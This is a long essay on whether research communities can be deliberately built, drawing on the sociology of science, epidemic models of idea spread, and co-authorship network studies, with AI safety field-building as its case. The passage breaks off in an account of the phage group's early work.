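# Can research communities be deliberately built? The evidence, with AI safety as a case

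## What it would mean to build a research community

A research community is a group of researchers who read, criticise and build on one another's work. Many formed without a plan, but foundations, governments, universities and activists have also tried to build them deliberately, often in small, young fields, by paying for fellowships, courses, workshops, journals and shared offices. This is usually called field-building, though some funders prefer capacity-building. It is meant to enlarge or improve a field rather than to answer its questions. AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, is a useful modern case because people set out to build the field and left records of what they did.

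It is hard to find out whether field-building works. Historians write about the fields that flourished, and few people document efforts that ended early, such as a seminar series that stopped after two years. Most successful fields also had both funding and favorable outside events while they grew, so it is unclear how much credit the funders deserve.

### Fields, communities and scenes

A field is a set of researchers, with their problems, methods and institutions, who recognise one another as working in one area. A research community is narrower, since two people in the same field can hold grants from the same programme and attend the same conference without ever having read each other's work. The economist Paul David, in *Communication Norms and the Collective Cognitive Performance of 'Invisible Colleges'*, treats research communities as networks in which ideas circulate, gain acceptance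 as reliable knowledge and recombine into new ideas. People in these networks also pick up the unwritten skills they need to interpret a result or put it to use. On this account, researchers who share a topic are not yet a community if they don't exchange ideas.

David's title borrows an older term, "invisible college", from the sociology of science. Its modern use goes back to Derek de Solla Price, who was measuring the growth of the scientific literature in 1963. According to Information Matters' *Prosopography for Mapping Science and Visibilizing Invisible Colleges Part 2* (2021), Price used the term for the informal personal contact among an elite of scientists scattered round the world. The sociologist Diana Crane then investigated whether this contact existed. In *How Scientists Communicate*, Crane (1989) recalled that the questions at the time were whether scientists talked to one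 another about their research, whether they formed groups in any meaningful sense, or whether they only read each other's work. She used questionnaires and publication records on 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology. According to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, she concluded that researchers in a field form subgroups with strong informal ties, and in 1972 she defined the invisible college as "a communication network of a subgroup of researchers within a research area".

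These data do not show that creating a network will make a field grow. Crane calls the model "highly speculative" and the data behind it very limited, and notes that the model describes change over time while each study looked at a single moment. A field that is growing for some other reason will also draw in people who then get to know one another. Zuccala (2006), in *Modeling the invisible college*, argues that the term "invisible college" covers both a structure (who has ties to whom) and a social process (what those people do together), and that an invisible college needs both. A funder can create much of the structure by paying for travel, but the social process is presumably harder to bring about with money.

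A creative cluster is an unusually productive concentration of people in one place, period or network. The musician Brian Eno calls this "scenius", which he defines as "the talent of a whole community", as distinct from genius, the talent of an individual. *the death and life of great scenius*, by the blogger visakanv, dates Eno's first use of the word to about 1993. Eno told the story behind it in a BBC lecture, *Children learn through play, but adults play through art* (2015). About 25 years earlier, he had gone to an exhibition of early twentieth-century Russian painting in London, believing that he knew the period well, but he had never heard of about 70 of the roughly 150 artists on show. He thought these painters were really good, only a little below Kandinsky, and wondered why so much had been going on at once. He credited the scene around the painters, which included wealthy collectors,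 people with nice apartments for parties, owners of empty rooms who would give an unknown artist a show, and galleries competing for the best young artists.

Eno also compares a scene to an ecosystem, in which nobody can tell which parts are important and the loss of one part may cause a collapse elsewhere. If he is right, anyone who hopes to build a scene would not know which parts of an existing scene to copy.

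### Four outcomes that can come apart

Deliberately building a research community could mean at least four things. The field may gain people, usually counted in full-time equivalents (one FTE is one person's full working time). Those people may interact more. Their work may be better than it would otherwise have been. The field may also gain lasting institutions, such as journals, departments and a standard training route. At best, it then becomes self-sustaining, meaning that it recruits and trains at least as many people as it loses, without special outside support.

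An invented example shows how a programme can achieve the first and fail at the third. Suppose a foundation thinks too few people study drug-resistant fungi. It pays for forty fellowships a year for five years, and since most fellows stay, the number of researchers on the subject goes from 60 to 220. But each fellow needs a publication within twelve months to have a chance at the next grant, so nearly all of them make the safe choice and repeat a known survey of resistant strains in one more hospital. Meanwhile, the five people who used to do the hardest experiments spend their afternoons reading applications. After five years the foundation can truthfully announce that the field has more than tripled, but nobody understands resistance any better than the original 60 would have by themselves.

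Connection, good work and lasting institutions don't always occur together. Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, acquired institutions quickly. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, and by 1984 the share requiring one was 84%. Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) quotes these figures from the historian Robert Baker and notes that people still debate whether the change was for the better. The Algonquin Round Table, a lunch group of New York writers in the 1920s that often appears on lists of creative clusters, had plenty of connection among its members and produced some admired work, but left no significant institution behind.

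### Design, spontaneity and better odds

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded much AI safety work, commissioned Muehlhauser's study partly to guide its own grants, and it contains the best short case for design. Muehlhauser concludes that people have already tried most of the "obvious" methods for building up a young field, and that "those methods often work". For academic research he means workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, centres and the like. Bioethics is the case he studied most closely. Foundations gave substantial early money to its first two major institutes, and he estimates that $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s likely played a major part in transforming medical ethics. The bioethicists took over a subject that had belonged to doctors, and many doctors resented it. (Organised efforts to change what a field studies or how,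 against resistance, are what the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross call scientific/intellectual movements.)

Advocates of field-building in AI safety share this confidence. Asya Bergal argues in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that people in technical or policy jobs at AI safety organisations might have more impact by doing capacity-building instead. In a September 2026 post collected under the EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety*, the organisation Kairos announces that it has raised $50 million for "talent infrastructure".

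The opposing view is that creative communities arise by themselves and that planning spoils them. The writer Kevin Kelly, in *Scenius, or Communal Genius* (2008), drew this view from Camp 4, a campground in Yosemite where generations of rock climbers lived and learned from one another. Visitors had to carry everything in on their backs, which kept out the half-hearted, and without cars people stayed around. A sponsor who built a road to help them would have removed both advantages. Kelly concludes that the best anyone can do is "NOT KILL IT", which means not formalising a scene or moving it to better quarters. The essay does name conditions that help, including applause for risky moves, quick sharing of tools and techniques, and neighbours who tolerate odd behaviour. But a scene also depends on the right pioneers and some flash of excitement at the start, which nobody can arrange. Kelly observes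 that many cities have tried to reproduce Silicon Valley and very few have come close.

The worry also applies to research. Money attracts people who want money, and a formal programme tends to reward whatever its administrators can see. But Kelly argues from examples and does not count how many planned and unplanned groups did well. One of the examples points the other way. Building 20 at MIT was shabby and informal, as Kelly stresses, but MIT built it in 1943 for a wartime radar laboratory funded by the American government.

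A position between these two is that nobody can make such a community to order, but people can raise its chances. Eno's account of his own career fits this well. He credits luck, but also a free art school, unemployment benefit, public libraries, the health service and the BBC, where the broadcaster John Peel played Eno's band, Roxy Music, before it had a record company. The founders of those institutions had social purposes and weren't trying to produce a particular band. The study of invisible colleges provides a smaller example. In the late 1960s, American sociologists had little interest in the sociology of science. Price invited several researchers who were already beginning to work on the subject to a small conference in his office at Yale. Crane, who was one of them, describes it as a specific attempt to encourage such research. The researchers were interested before they met, but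 bringing them together may have helped.

The middle position is attractive, but it risks becoming impossible to refute, because its defenders can attribute every success to better odds and every failure to bad luck. Testing it would require many attempts, and a comparison of how often communities form where somebody helped and in similar places where nobody did. The helped groups should do worse if planning spoils communities, reliably better if design works, and better on average but with many failures if the middle position is right.

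### Why a field's growth proves little by itself

That comparison is one form of a general problem. To know what a programme achieved, we have to know what would have happened without it (the counterfactual), which we can't observe. Muehlhauser's reading left him with the sense that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without money from the early foundations, but he adds that "it's hard to know for sure".

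An outside cause is an event that makes a field grow but that field-builders did not produce, such as a scandal, a war or a new technology. Bioethics had several, including heart transplants, which raised questions that doctors had never faced, and the public scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which American government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Outside causes may not be enough on their own. Baker points out that new medical technologies were just as disruptive in Europe, where the medical societies kept control of medical ethics. The American Medical Association had left medical ethics to each doctor's conscience, so the foundations were paying people to work on a subject that nobody controlled.

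Selection effects are misleading patterns caused by the choice of which cases or people to study. The popular essay *Conjuring Scenius* offers a toolkit for creating new scenes, based on an analysis of "history's most successful examples". But many undistinguished groups of friends have met weekly in a pub, just as some brilliant ones did, so a list of successes cannot show that the meetings made the difference. Muehlhauser's cases are less one-sided because they include two fields that grew very slowly, cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of later revival) and molecular nanotechnology. He suspects this was partly because their advocates courted the public before doing much technical work and disparaged scientists in neighboring fields. Still, he chose cases partly because good sources about them existed, and fields that die within a few years seldom leave any.

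In a natural experiment, an accident or a policy changes one condition for some researchers and not for others, almost as a random trial would. For example, when the Jussieu campus in Paris had to remove its asbestos, laboratories moved between buildings and scientists got new neighbours they had not chosen. If pairs who ended up close together then collaborate more than comparable pairs who did not, the reason cannot be that they chose congenial neighbours. Such evidence is much stronger on cause but much narrower in scope, since it concerns one ingredient of a community in a place that already had scientists.

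### The disputed edge of AI safety

A further difficulty for AI safety is that people disagree about what belongs to it. The label covers theoretical work on aligning advanced systems with human interests, technical research on making models reliable and understanding their inner workings, tests for dangerous capabilities, and proposals for governing AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes three conceptions of the field. On the broadest, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, which brings in work on bias, privacy and misinformation. A narrower conception, which they find in the self-descriptions of many researchers and organisations, restricts the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems. The third treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, with its methods of identifying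 hazards and estimating and managing risks. This would exclude most of the philosophical arguments and many of the governance proposals. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broadest conception. They argue that it best explains why such different projects count as one field, and that it would do most to reduce harm, since the field's boundaries affect who collaborates with whom and which experts policymakers hear. They answer the objection that it includes everything by arguing that some work on AI and ethics has other aims, such as research on whether those who hold power through AI hold it legitimately.

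They argue about which concept would be best to have, which doesn't establish who reads whose work. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a community that formed when several overlapping groups merged. The groups shared an interest in effective altruism (a movement to do good by evidence and calculation), the long-term future and risks to human survival. Its members also circulate knowledge through their own channels outside the journals, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports, so a count of peer-reviewed papers would miss part of what they do. Someone who works on biased hiring software may belong to a different research community from these people under any definition, even if the broad definition puts them in the same field.

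The choice of boundary also changes what a programme appears to have achieved. If a fellowship persuades a privacy researcher to work on catastrophic risk instead, AI safety gains a person under the narrow definition but stays the same size under the broad one.

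## Theories and growth models of new fields

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi made the best-known argument against planning a research community. Sociologists have since asked why some new fields attract researchers and academic positions while others disappear. A group of physicists, mathematicians and historians has used equations from epidemiology to describe how fast fields grow. These accounts differ on how much of a field someone can build. The growth equations also give a precise definition of a field that no longer needs help.

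### Polanyi's case against central direction

Polanyi (1962) pointed out in *The Republic of Science* that isolated scientists would soon run out of worthwhile problems, because new problems come from other people's results. People shelling peas, by contrast, would get through just as many in separate rooms. Even scientists who choose their own problems and take no orders therefore coordinate their work by adjusting to what others have just achieved, mostly by reading their publications.

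Polanyi compares scientific research to a giant jigsaw puzzle that many helpers must finish quickly. They do well only if they work on one puzzle in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the rest can look for the next step it makes possible. If the pieces were divided among the helpers, few in any one heap would fit together. A team whose members each had a full set would hardly outdo its best member working alone. A supervisor who chose every move would limit the group to what one person could work out, and Polanyi thought central direction would do the same to science.

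Polanyi also argued that nobody can aim research at a practical benefit, because nobody can foresee the benefit. In January 1945, on a BBC programme, he and Bertrand Russell tried to think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi concluded: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." The example is awkward for him, though, because a government project with a fixed goal built the bomb. He says he has "merely set aside" the large amount of work in industrial and government laboratories. The philosopher Márta Fehér explains that he drew a sharp line between pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, and applied science, which seeks useful knowledge. His argument is about pure science, whereas much of AI safety, like much of medicine, is applied or a mix of the two.

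Polanyi's main historical evidence is a failed attempt at planning. In the summer of 1945 the committee that distributed government money to British universities asked the Royal Society for lists of neglected subjects, so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped write the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. A year later the society sent the universities seven recommendations for new schools of research. One was for a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned it to Polanyi, who was a professor of chemistry there. He thought universities should instead hire the most eminent person they could get. Manchester's physics chair had gone in turn to Schuster, Rutherford, Bragg and Blackett, each of whom worked on something rare at the time.

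The Royal Society and Manchester cases are weak evidence against field-building. The Royal Society wrote lists with no money or posts attached, so we can learn little from its failure about a funder who offers both. Manchester is only one department, and it chose very well.

Polanyi objects to telling scientists which problems to work on, but he still gives funders a role. He wants them to move money from exhausted fields to the "growing points" of science, and he doesn't mind whether the money is public or private, as long as it follows scientific opinion. He defines scientific opinion as the shared judgement of scientists who each know their own speciality and neighbouring ones, so that their overlapping knowledge covers all of science. He also holds that scientists must learn their methods as apprentices learn a craft, because nobody can write the methods down completely. His argument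 therefore allows funders to pay for apprenticeships and to help scientists follow one another's work.

Timing is the harder problem for a young field. Polanyi identifies a growing point by the rising number of distinguished scientists in the subject. A funder who waits for this sign will arrive after the field has started, and Polanyi's argument gives little guidance on who should pay before then. He accepts that scientific opinion will sometimes suppress original work for a time, but thinks the risk is worth taking to keep out cranks.

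### Movements that organise

Frickel and Gross (2005) describe new fields in more political terms. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* combines research on ideas, science and social movements. In their account, a scientific/intellectual movement is organised, meets resistance and has a fairly coherent programme that its core members knowingly pursue. It is political because its success would shift jobs, attention and prestige from some people to others. It is also temporary, ending when it fails or when its programme becomes ordinary.

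They offer four propositions about when such movements appear and succeed:

1. A movement is more likely to appear when high-status people in a field are unhappy with its main tendencies.
2. It is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to key resources, such as research money, jobs, rare equipment and prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed the more access it has to places where members can have sustained contact with possible recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, retreats and university departments.
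4. Its success depends on members presenting its ideas in ways that connect with the concerns of people already in the field.

A funder can pay for jobs and retreats, and can help people explain themselves to outsiders. It is harder for a funder to create discontent among eminent people, but it can look for those who already think their discipline has gone wrong. This suggests that a programme should begin by finding such people, and that it will struggle if there are none.

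Frickel and Gross used failed movements as well as successful ones, which partly protects their theory from the selection effects in lists of famous scenes. But they claim only that each condition makes success more likely, without estimating by how much. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* objects that their article is less a general theory than a set of generalisations about helpful conditions, with little on how institutions and networks worked in particular cases. The theory also risks circularity. A movement that is doing well attracts money, posts and speaking invitations, so anyone who looks back will find that the successful movements had resources.

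Frickel himself was cautious about putting the theory to practical use. In 2014 Muehlhauser, in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, asked him who might apply this kind of research. Frickel replied that the theory was "still under development" as a recipe for building collective action among experts. He expected case studies to remain essential, but said that by themselves they reveal little about the wider forces that produce movements. He also wanted explicit comparisons between disciplines, countries and kinds of institution. He was working on a way to identify movements systematically over long periods, but hadn't found one.

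In the same interview he said it is largely a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science. Good ideas are necessary but not enough, and ideas win when their champions organise support. He added that people who deny climate change understood this before climate scientists did, and built a movement that blocked policy. Because the theory is about influence, a field-builder could satisfy all four propositions and still promote a bad research programme.

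### From a loose network to a specialty

The sociologist Nicholas Mullins, partly with Belver Griffith, worked out how a handful of scientists with a new idea turn into an established specialty. He started with the phage group, biologists who studied the viruses that infect bacteria and helped to found molecular biology, and later applied the same scheme to American sociology. Quality Research International describes the scheme in detail. Mullins tracked four kinds of tie: serious discussion of current research, joint authorship, the training of students, and work in the same laboratory. As a group forms more of these ties, it passes through four stages.

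| Stage | What the group looks like |
|---|---|
| Normal | Two or more established scientists have moved to a similar new view of a problem. They may not know one another, and they train no groups of students in it. |
| Network | Pairs and trios talk regularly, though the contacts keep changing. They recruit one another and take on students, and the successful ones agree on a statement of their programme. |
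| Cluster | Three or more researchers with doctorates, plus graduate students, gather at one or a few institutions. They know that they are a group, and outsiders have a name for them. |
| Specialty | Students get posts elsewhere, the group disperses, and universities train and hire people for recognised roles in the subject. |

Most groups never get this far. According to Mullins, a network goes no further unless it makes a research breakthrough, and a cluster needs a shared theoretical direction, a training centre, a person who organises the others, and some luck. A funder can pay for the centre and perhaps for the organiser, but the rest is harder to supply. When a cluster does become a specialty, it grows more impersonal and its members lose their community spirit. If Mullins is right, a funder who tries to keep a successful group together in one building may be holding it back.

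The scheme is clear enough to use, but it rests mostly on one group of biologists, and only a few unsystematic examples suggest that it applies elsewhere. Mullins doesn't explain how some groups get money and posts while others don't. Quality Research International similarly complains that research on invisible colleges treats such groups as natural and doesn't explain how they form, which field-builders need to know. Parker's *Island Time* (2025) returns to theory groups and how they produce scientific knowledge.

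Randall Collins gave personal contact an even larger role in *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), a history of networks of philosophers in Europe and Asia. He found that eminent philosophers tended to have eminent teachers, pupils or rivals whom they knew in person. He argued that people can get ideas from books, but that intense face-to-face meetings give them the energy to work on those ideas and a sense of which questions are worth the effort. Teachers pass both on to pupils, in chains that last for generations. He also claimed that only about three to six schools of thought can hold a community's attention at once, and that surplus schools fail to recruit successors or merge with others.

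Rivals are therefore useful to a school, as long as there aren't too many of them. In a later essay, *On the acrimoniousness of intellectual disputes* (2002), Collins argued that intellectuals carry out their conflicts differently from street gangs, ethnic movements or states, and that these conflicts need their own theory. However, his evidence comes mainly from people whom later generations remembered, and a philosopher with famous pupils is more likely to be remembered. It is also unclear whether the limit on the number of rivals applies to sciences, where a crowded field can split into specialties that ignore one another.

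### Where the theories disagree

The invented foundation discussed earlier pays for forty fellowships a year on drug-resistant fungi. Polanyi would expect it to get many researchers and few discoveries, unless able scientists were already moving towards the subject. Frickel and Gross would want to know whether senior figures in mycology were dissatisfied, and whether the fellows worked in departments full of students who might join them. Mullins would rather fund a dozen fellows in two laboratories with a common research programme than forty at forty universities. Collins would ask how many rival approaches to resistance already existed, because if there were six, a seventh would probably have to displace one of them.

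These accounts also differ on the role of sceptics. Frickel and Gross treat them as the resistance that defines a movement, and Collins sees them as part of what keeps a school going. In the epidemic models, they mostly reduce the number of potential recruits.

The theories also differ in what they count as success. A movement could win posts and prestige while producing nothing that Polanyi would call an advance. Mullins counts a specialty that has scattered across fifty universities as a success, though a visitor looking for the old excitement would report that the community had died. None of these writers says much about outside causes. A rival account, *Toward a General Theory*, includes "exogenous shocks" among its basic elements, but it covers any social arena in which groups compete, rather than research in particular.

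### Ideas as slow epidemics

Feynman diagrams are simple line drawings that help physicists keep track of long calculations about particles. Richard Feynman and Freeman Dyson introduced them in the late 1940s, and the historian David Kaiser later traced, author by author, how physicists learned them from one another. *The power of a good idea* (Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias, Kaiser and colleagues, 2006) used this history to test whether equations for the spread of disease could describe the spread of an idea. The team went page by page through the main physics journals of the United States and Japan from 1949 to 1954, and of the Soviet Union from 1952 to 1959, and counted the authors who used or discussed the diagrams.

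The simplest of their models divides physicists into three groups. S is the number who might take up the diagrams, I the number who use them, and R the number who have stopped. N is the total. The groups change at these rates:

dS/dt = Λ − βSI/N − μS

dI/dt = βSI/N − (γ + μ)I

dR/dt = γI − μR

Λ (lambda) is the number of new physicists who arrive each year, such as graduate students. The contact rate β (beta) is the number of people each user meets in a year, multiplied by the chance that a meeting leads to adoption. Only meetings with people in group S can produce a new user, so the model multiplies β by S/N. Users lose interest at rate γ (gamma), and people leave the population at rate μ (mu).

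The number of users grows from a small start only if each user wins more than one other before stopping. Epidemiologists call this number the basic reproduction number, R₀. When nearly everybody is still a potential recruit, it is the contact rate multiplied by the average time for which a person stays a user:

R₀ = β / (γ + μ)

In the best fit for the United States, each user won only about one new user every two years but stayed a user for about 22 years, which gives an R₀ of 12. The diagrams spread because physicists who had learned them kept using them, whereas influenza spreads by infecting people quickly during a short illness.

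Two further groups make the model more realistic. Incubators, E, have met the idea and are still learning it. Sceptics, Z, reject it and may turn others against it. There were real sceptics in this case. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau kept the diagrams out of his famous seminar and told an interested student that it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions. A sceptic can also arouse somebody's interest by accident, and the model allows for this. The equation for users then becomes:

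dI/dt = pβSI/N + ρEI/N + εE − μI

In this model, a share p of those who meet the idea adopt it at once, and most of the others become incubators. Incubators become users either through more contact with existing users (at rate ρ) or by finishing learning (at rate ε). R₀ is the contact rate multiplied by the time spent as a user, 1/μ, and by the share of contacted people who eventually adopt, (ε + pμ)/(ε + μ).

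The curves follow the data closely. With all the extra groups, the best American fit misses by an average of 1.5 authors per data point, against 2.8 for the simplest model. The improvement is much smaller for Japan and the Soviet Union. The estimates of R₀ are less steady:

| Best-fit R₀ | Simplest model | With incubators | With incubators and sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 38 | 18 |
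| Japan | 50 | 150 | 75 |
| Soviet Union | 6 | 53 | 19 |

Japan comes first in every model, but the estimates vary several-fold between models. Bettencourt and colleagues also had to restrict each rate to a plausible range. When they fitted the fullest model to the American data, four of the eight rates and probabilities came out at the edge of their range or within about one per cent of it, so the ranges probably determined those values more than the data did. The data fitted about equally well whether the users or the sceptics were going to win in the long run, so a funder in 1954 could not have used six years of good data to predict the winner. The researchers therefore kept only the solutions in which the diagrams won, as they did in fact.

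For a field-builder, the history is more useful than the numbers. Japanese physicists were short of money and basic supplies, but in 1948 they founded an Elementary Particle Theory Group, which published an informal newsletter and circulated unpublished papers. Several of them visited Princeton, where Dyson was working. From 1949 Japan's university system expanded tenfold, and young physicists took Feynman diagrams with them to new institutions. Organisation may have made up for poverty, but Japanese researchers also had less to learn because they had already developed similar methods. In the Soviet Union, the Cold War ended informal contact with American physicists just months before the diagrams appeared. Soviet physicists took them up at a comparable rate only after long visits resumed in 1955.

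In all three countries, nearly every adopter had dealt repeatedly with other users before using the diagrams, and in only one known case did physicists learn them well enough from texts alone. More than 80% of the early adopters were graduate students or postdocs (researchers on short contracts after their doctorate). Older physicists did not retrain. This supports Frickel and Gross's point about sustained contact with recruits, at least for a technique that takes practice. Their point may not hold for an idea that people can pick up from one lecture.

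### The threshold for a self-sustaining field

None of these equations has a term for a fellowship programme. A simplified version can include one. The following is an illustration with invented numbers, not a model of any real field:

dI/dt = (b − g)I + F

I is the number of active researchers. Each draws in an average of b new researchers a year through teaching, supervision or example, and a share g of active researchers leave each year. Outside programmes bring in another F people a year. Here b replaces βS/N in the epidemic model, and g replaces γ + μ.

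Let b be 0.15 and g be 0.25, so that the average researcher stays for four years and recruits 0.6 successors. Fellowships bring in another 50 people a year. A field that starts with 100 researchers gains about 38 in its first year and doubles in just under three years. Growth then slows because the gap between departures and members' recruits widens as the field grows. The field levels off at 500 researchers, where that gap reaches 50 people a year and the fellowships exactly fill it. If the fellowships stop, the field halves in about seven years.

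If b exceeds g, the field grows without outside money, which only makes it grow faster. The threshold for a self-sustaining field is therefore b = g, where each researcher recruits one successor on average before leaving. A field exactly at the threshold stops growing when a programme ends but does not shrink.

The funder could enlarge the field in the example by doubling the fellowships to 100 a year, or by keeping them at 50 and paying for longer posts, so that the average stay rises from four years to eight and g falls to 0.125. After ten years the two policies give almost the same result, with 669 researchers under the first and 696 under the second. If the fellowships then end but the average stay under the second policy remains eight years, ten years later the field with more fellowships has shrunk to 246 people, while the field with longer careers has grown to 894.

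So a builder who wants to stop paying eventually has to change b or g. Spending more on F isn't enough unless the people it brings in become unusually good recruiters. Supervisors who take students raise b, and so do meetings where students can find them. Permanent jobs lower g. A programme can also lower b, for instance by taking up the time of the few people able to supervise. In slides on their research, Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues ask whether funding agencies should give money to students, meetings or individual investigators.

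The example also shows why a rising head count can't establish that a field such as AI safety has crossed the threshold. In its first few years, the field that depends on fellowships looks much like one that is taking off. To tell them apart, we would need to know where the recruits came from and how long they stayed, or to see what happened when a programme closed. Even with good records, some recruits would be hard to classify. A student who applies for a fellowship because a researcher recommended it belongs partly to b and partly to F, and might not have come without both.

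In the equation, a researcher who repeats a known survey counts as much as one who explains resistance. Because its rates are constant, it can't predict changes in b, which a scandal or a new technology can cause within a week. It also leaves out the shrinking supply of willing recruits, which lowers b and eventually stops growth even in a healthy field. Size itself may do some harm. According to *Finding Scientific Communities In Citation Graphs* (2020), Price thought communication probably becomes difficult in groups of more than 100.

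Competition for scientists is also missing. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) describes a model by Bruckner, Ebeling and Scharnhorst in which scientists move between several subfields as these grow and decline. One subfield may therefore grow by drawing scientists from another.

### When scattered groups join up

A head count also can't show whether the people in a field form a community. Bettencourt and Kaiser looked for communities in co-authorship records in *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (2008; journal version 2009). They had already found that epidemic models, with the rates of a slow disease that is hard to catch, described the growth of several other fields very well, including research on carbon nanotubes and H5N1 bird flu. For this paper, they drew the co-author networks of eight fields, linking any two people who had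 published together in the field.

Young fields usually consist of small separate groups. As a successful field develops, these groups join until most researchers belong to one large connected component, in which a chain of co-authors links any two people. This tends to happen once the average number of links per author passes a critical value, which differs from field to field. The greatest distance between any two connected researchers, measured along the shortest chain of co-authors, grows at first and then levels off at about 12 to 14 steps, even as more people join.

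Networks also become denser as they grow. Bettencourt and Kaiser found that the number of links is roughly proportional to the number of authors raised to a power α. If α is 1, the number of links per author stays the same as a field grows, and if α is above 1, it rises. The last column is calculated from their values of α.

| Field | Papers | α | Change in links per author when authors double |
|---|---|---|---|
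| Cosmological inflation | 5,135 | 1.38 | +30% |
| String theory | 9,766 | 1.36 | +28% |
| Cosmic strings | 2,443 | 1.21 | +16% |
| Quantum computing | 8,946 | 1.21 | +16% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 30,521 | 1.17 | +13% |
| Scrapie and prions | 11,074 | 1.12 | +9% |
| H5N1 influenza | 604 | 1.05 | +4% |
| Cold fusion | 871 | 0.99 | −1% |

Cold fusion is the claim that nuclear fusion can happen at ordinary temperatures. Its supporters never produced solid experimental proof. More than 1,600 authors published on it, but they stayed in small, separate groups. Bettencourt and Kaiser think that shared concepts and techniques connect a field by making it easier for researchers to work together. Two other fields fit this view. Quantum computing grew slightly for years without its collaboration network becoming denser, until new algorithms in the mid-1990s gave it a common framework. Research on H5N1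 bird flu grew because people feared a pandemic, and had perhaps not yet developed methods of its own. This case should interest funders because public alarm attracted researchers who remained only loosely connected.

Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that policies which increase contact between scientists may speed up discovery, but this doesn't follow from their data. By their account, a breakthrough comes first and the network joins up afterwards, so paying people to write papers together might produce the large component without the breakthrough. They also say that a large component is probably necessary for a successful field but not sufficient, because very large collections of patents and papers, which are not single fields, can join up in the same way. They had only one clear failure to compare with the successes, so we can't know from their study how many failed fields joined up before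 they failed.

Bettencourt and Kaiser do offer one explanation that involves deliberate design. In the second half of the twentieth century, scientists and policymakers built the postdoctoral system largely so that young researchers would circulate between laboratories. Each postdoc who moves links the co-authors at the old laboratory to those at the new one. Biomedical postdocs stay in each post about a third longer than those in physics and astronomy, which might explain why the biomedical networks became denser more slowly. Bettencourt and Kaiser call this idea preliminary, and it doesn't easily explain why cold fusion groups stayed apart. Perhaps few postdocs would risk their careers on a subject with such a bad reputation, in which case the groups were separate because the field was failing.

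## Close studies of creative research groups

Co-authorship records show who published together, but little about how a group began, who paid for it or what its members did when they met. Historians and sociologists have followed a few groups closely enough to answer those questions, and so to separate what people planned from what happened by luck.

### Bursts of achievement

The idea that talent appears in clusters is ancient. The Roman historian Velleius Paterculus thought clusters formed because people try to equal or surpass their contemporaries (recounted in Gorny, 2007, *Distribution of creativity*). In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton attributed golden ages to good heredity. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber listed the leading figures of many civilisations, including almost 2,400 from the West, in *Configurations of Culture Growth* (1944), and found that bursts of achievement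 came and went far faster than a population's heredity can change.

Kroeber concluded that cultures had held back more people of genius than they had helped to develop. *Genius in World Civilization* illustrates the point with a Mark Twain story in which the greatest poet in heaven is a tailor from Tennessee whose neighbours ignored his work. If most talent is wasted like this, there are plenty of capable people whom field-builders could help to develop.

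Kroeber's lists had an obvious weakness, since he chose the names himself. Gray (1966), in *A Measurement of Creativity in Western Civilization*, tried to be more systematic. He spent five years scoring over 6,000 artists, writers and philosophers from encyclopedias and about 30 specialised histories. A dramatist in his top class, such as Molière, counted for as much as 28 dramatists in the lowest. The totals showed several short peaks separated by long lulls, much as Kroeber had found. But Gray did the scoring himself, after he had predicted the peaks from a theory of interlocking economic, social and political cycles. When the years 1890 to 1910 came out far too high, he blamed critics for overrating recent work. He also left out Western scientists. Kroeber approved of the method, but told him that such ratings measure opinions of creativity and not creativity itself.

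Random events also cluster, so a few peaks on a chart do not prove much. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton assigned more than 5,000 European creators and anonymous works, from 700 BC to 1899, to 130 twenty-year generations, an average of about 40 per generation. If they had appeared independently and at a steady rate, most generations would have fallen within six or seven of that average, and Kroeber's golden ages and barren centuries differ by far more. But populations grew and record-keeping improved, so Simonton removed the long-term trends before looking for patterns. Chance alone would not make different kinds of achievement move together, but Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199* that 15 kinds tended to rise and fall in three groups, one of which included science and philosophy.

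So the clustering is probably real, although reputations may exaggerate it. (A minor painter from Renaissance Florence is more likely to have an encyclopedia entry than an equally good one from a town that historians ignore.) But this evidence is about whole nations over decades, so a foundation can't use it to judge whether a dozen biologists would do better work if they spent the summer together.

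### The phage group

Edgar and Wood's *Genetics and Development at the Threshold of Life* describes how the German physicist Max Delbrück went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1937 on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship and there came to see phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, as ideal material for finding out what a gene is. A phage can multiply in about half an hour, and an experimenter can count the results the next day on a dish of bacteria, without expensive equipment. Delbrück hoped this simple system would expose a paradox that required new laws of physics.

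At the end of 1940 he met Salvador Luria, an Italian microbiologist who had fled Europe. Once the United States entered the war, both men were citizens of enemy countries. Neither had to join the military projects that absorbed most American physicists, so they could continue studying phages.

Their most famous experiment began at a university dance, where Luria watched a colleague play a slot machine. Most plays paid nothing and a few paid a great deal. Luria realized that looking for a similar pattern in bacteria could settle how they become resistant to phages. If contact with the phage caused resistance, separate cultures should all contain roughly the same number of survivors. If resistance came from chance mutations before the phage arrived, most cultures should have few survivors, but a culture with an early mutation should have an enormous number, because the mutant had time to leave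 many descendants. Luria grew the cultures in Indiana and Delbrück worked out the mathematics in Tennessee. A few cultures did have enormous numbers of survivors, as the mutation hypothesis predicted, and Luria and Delbrück published the result in 1943.

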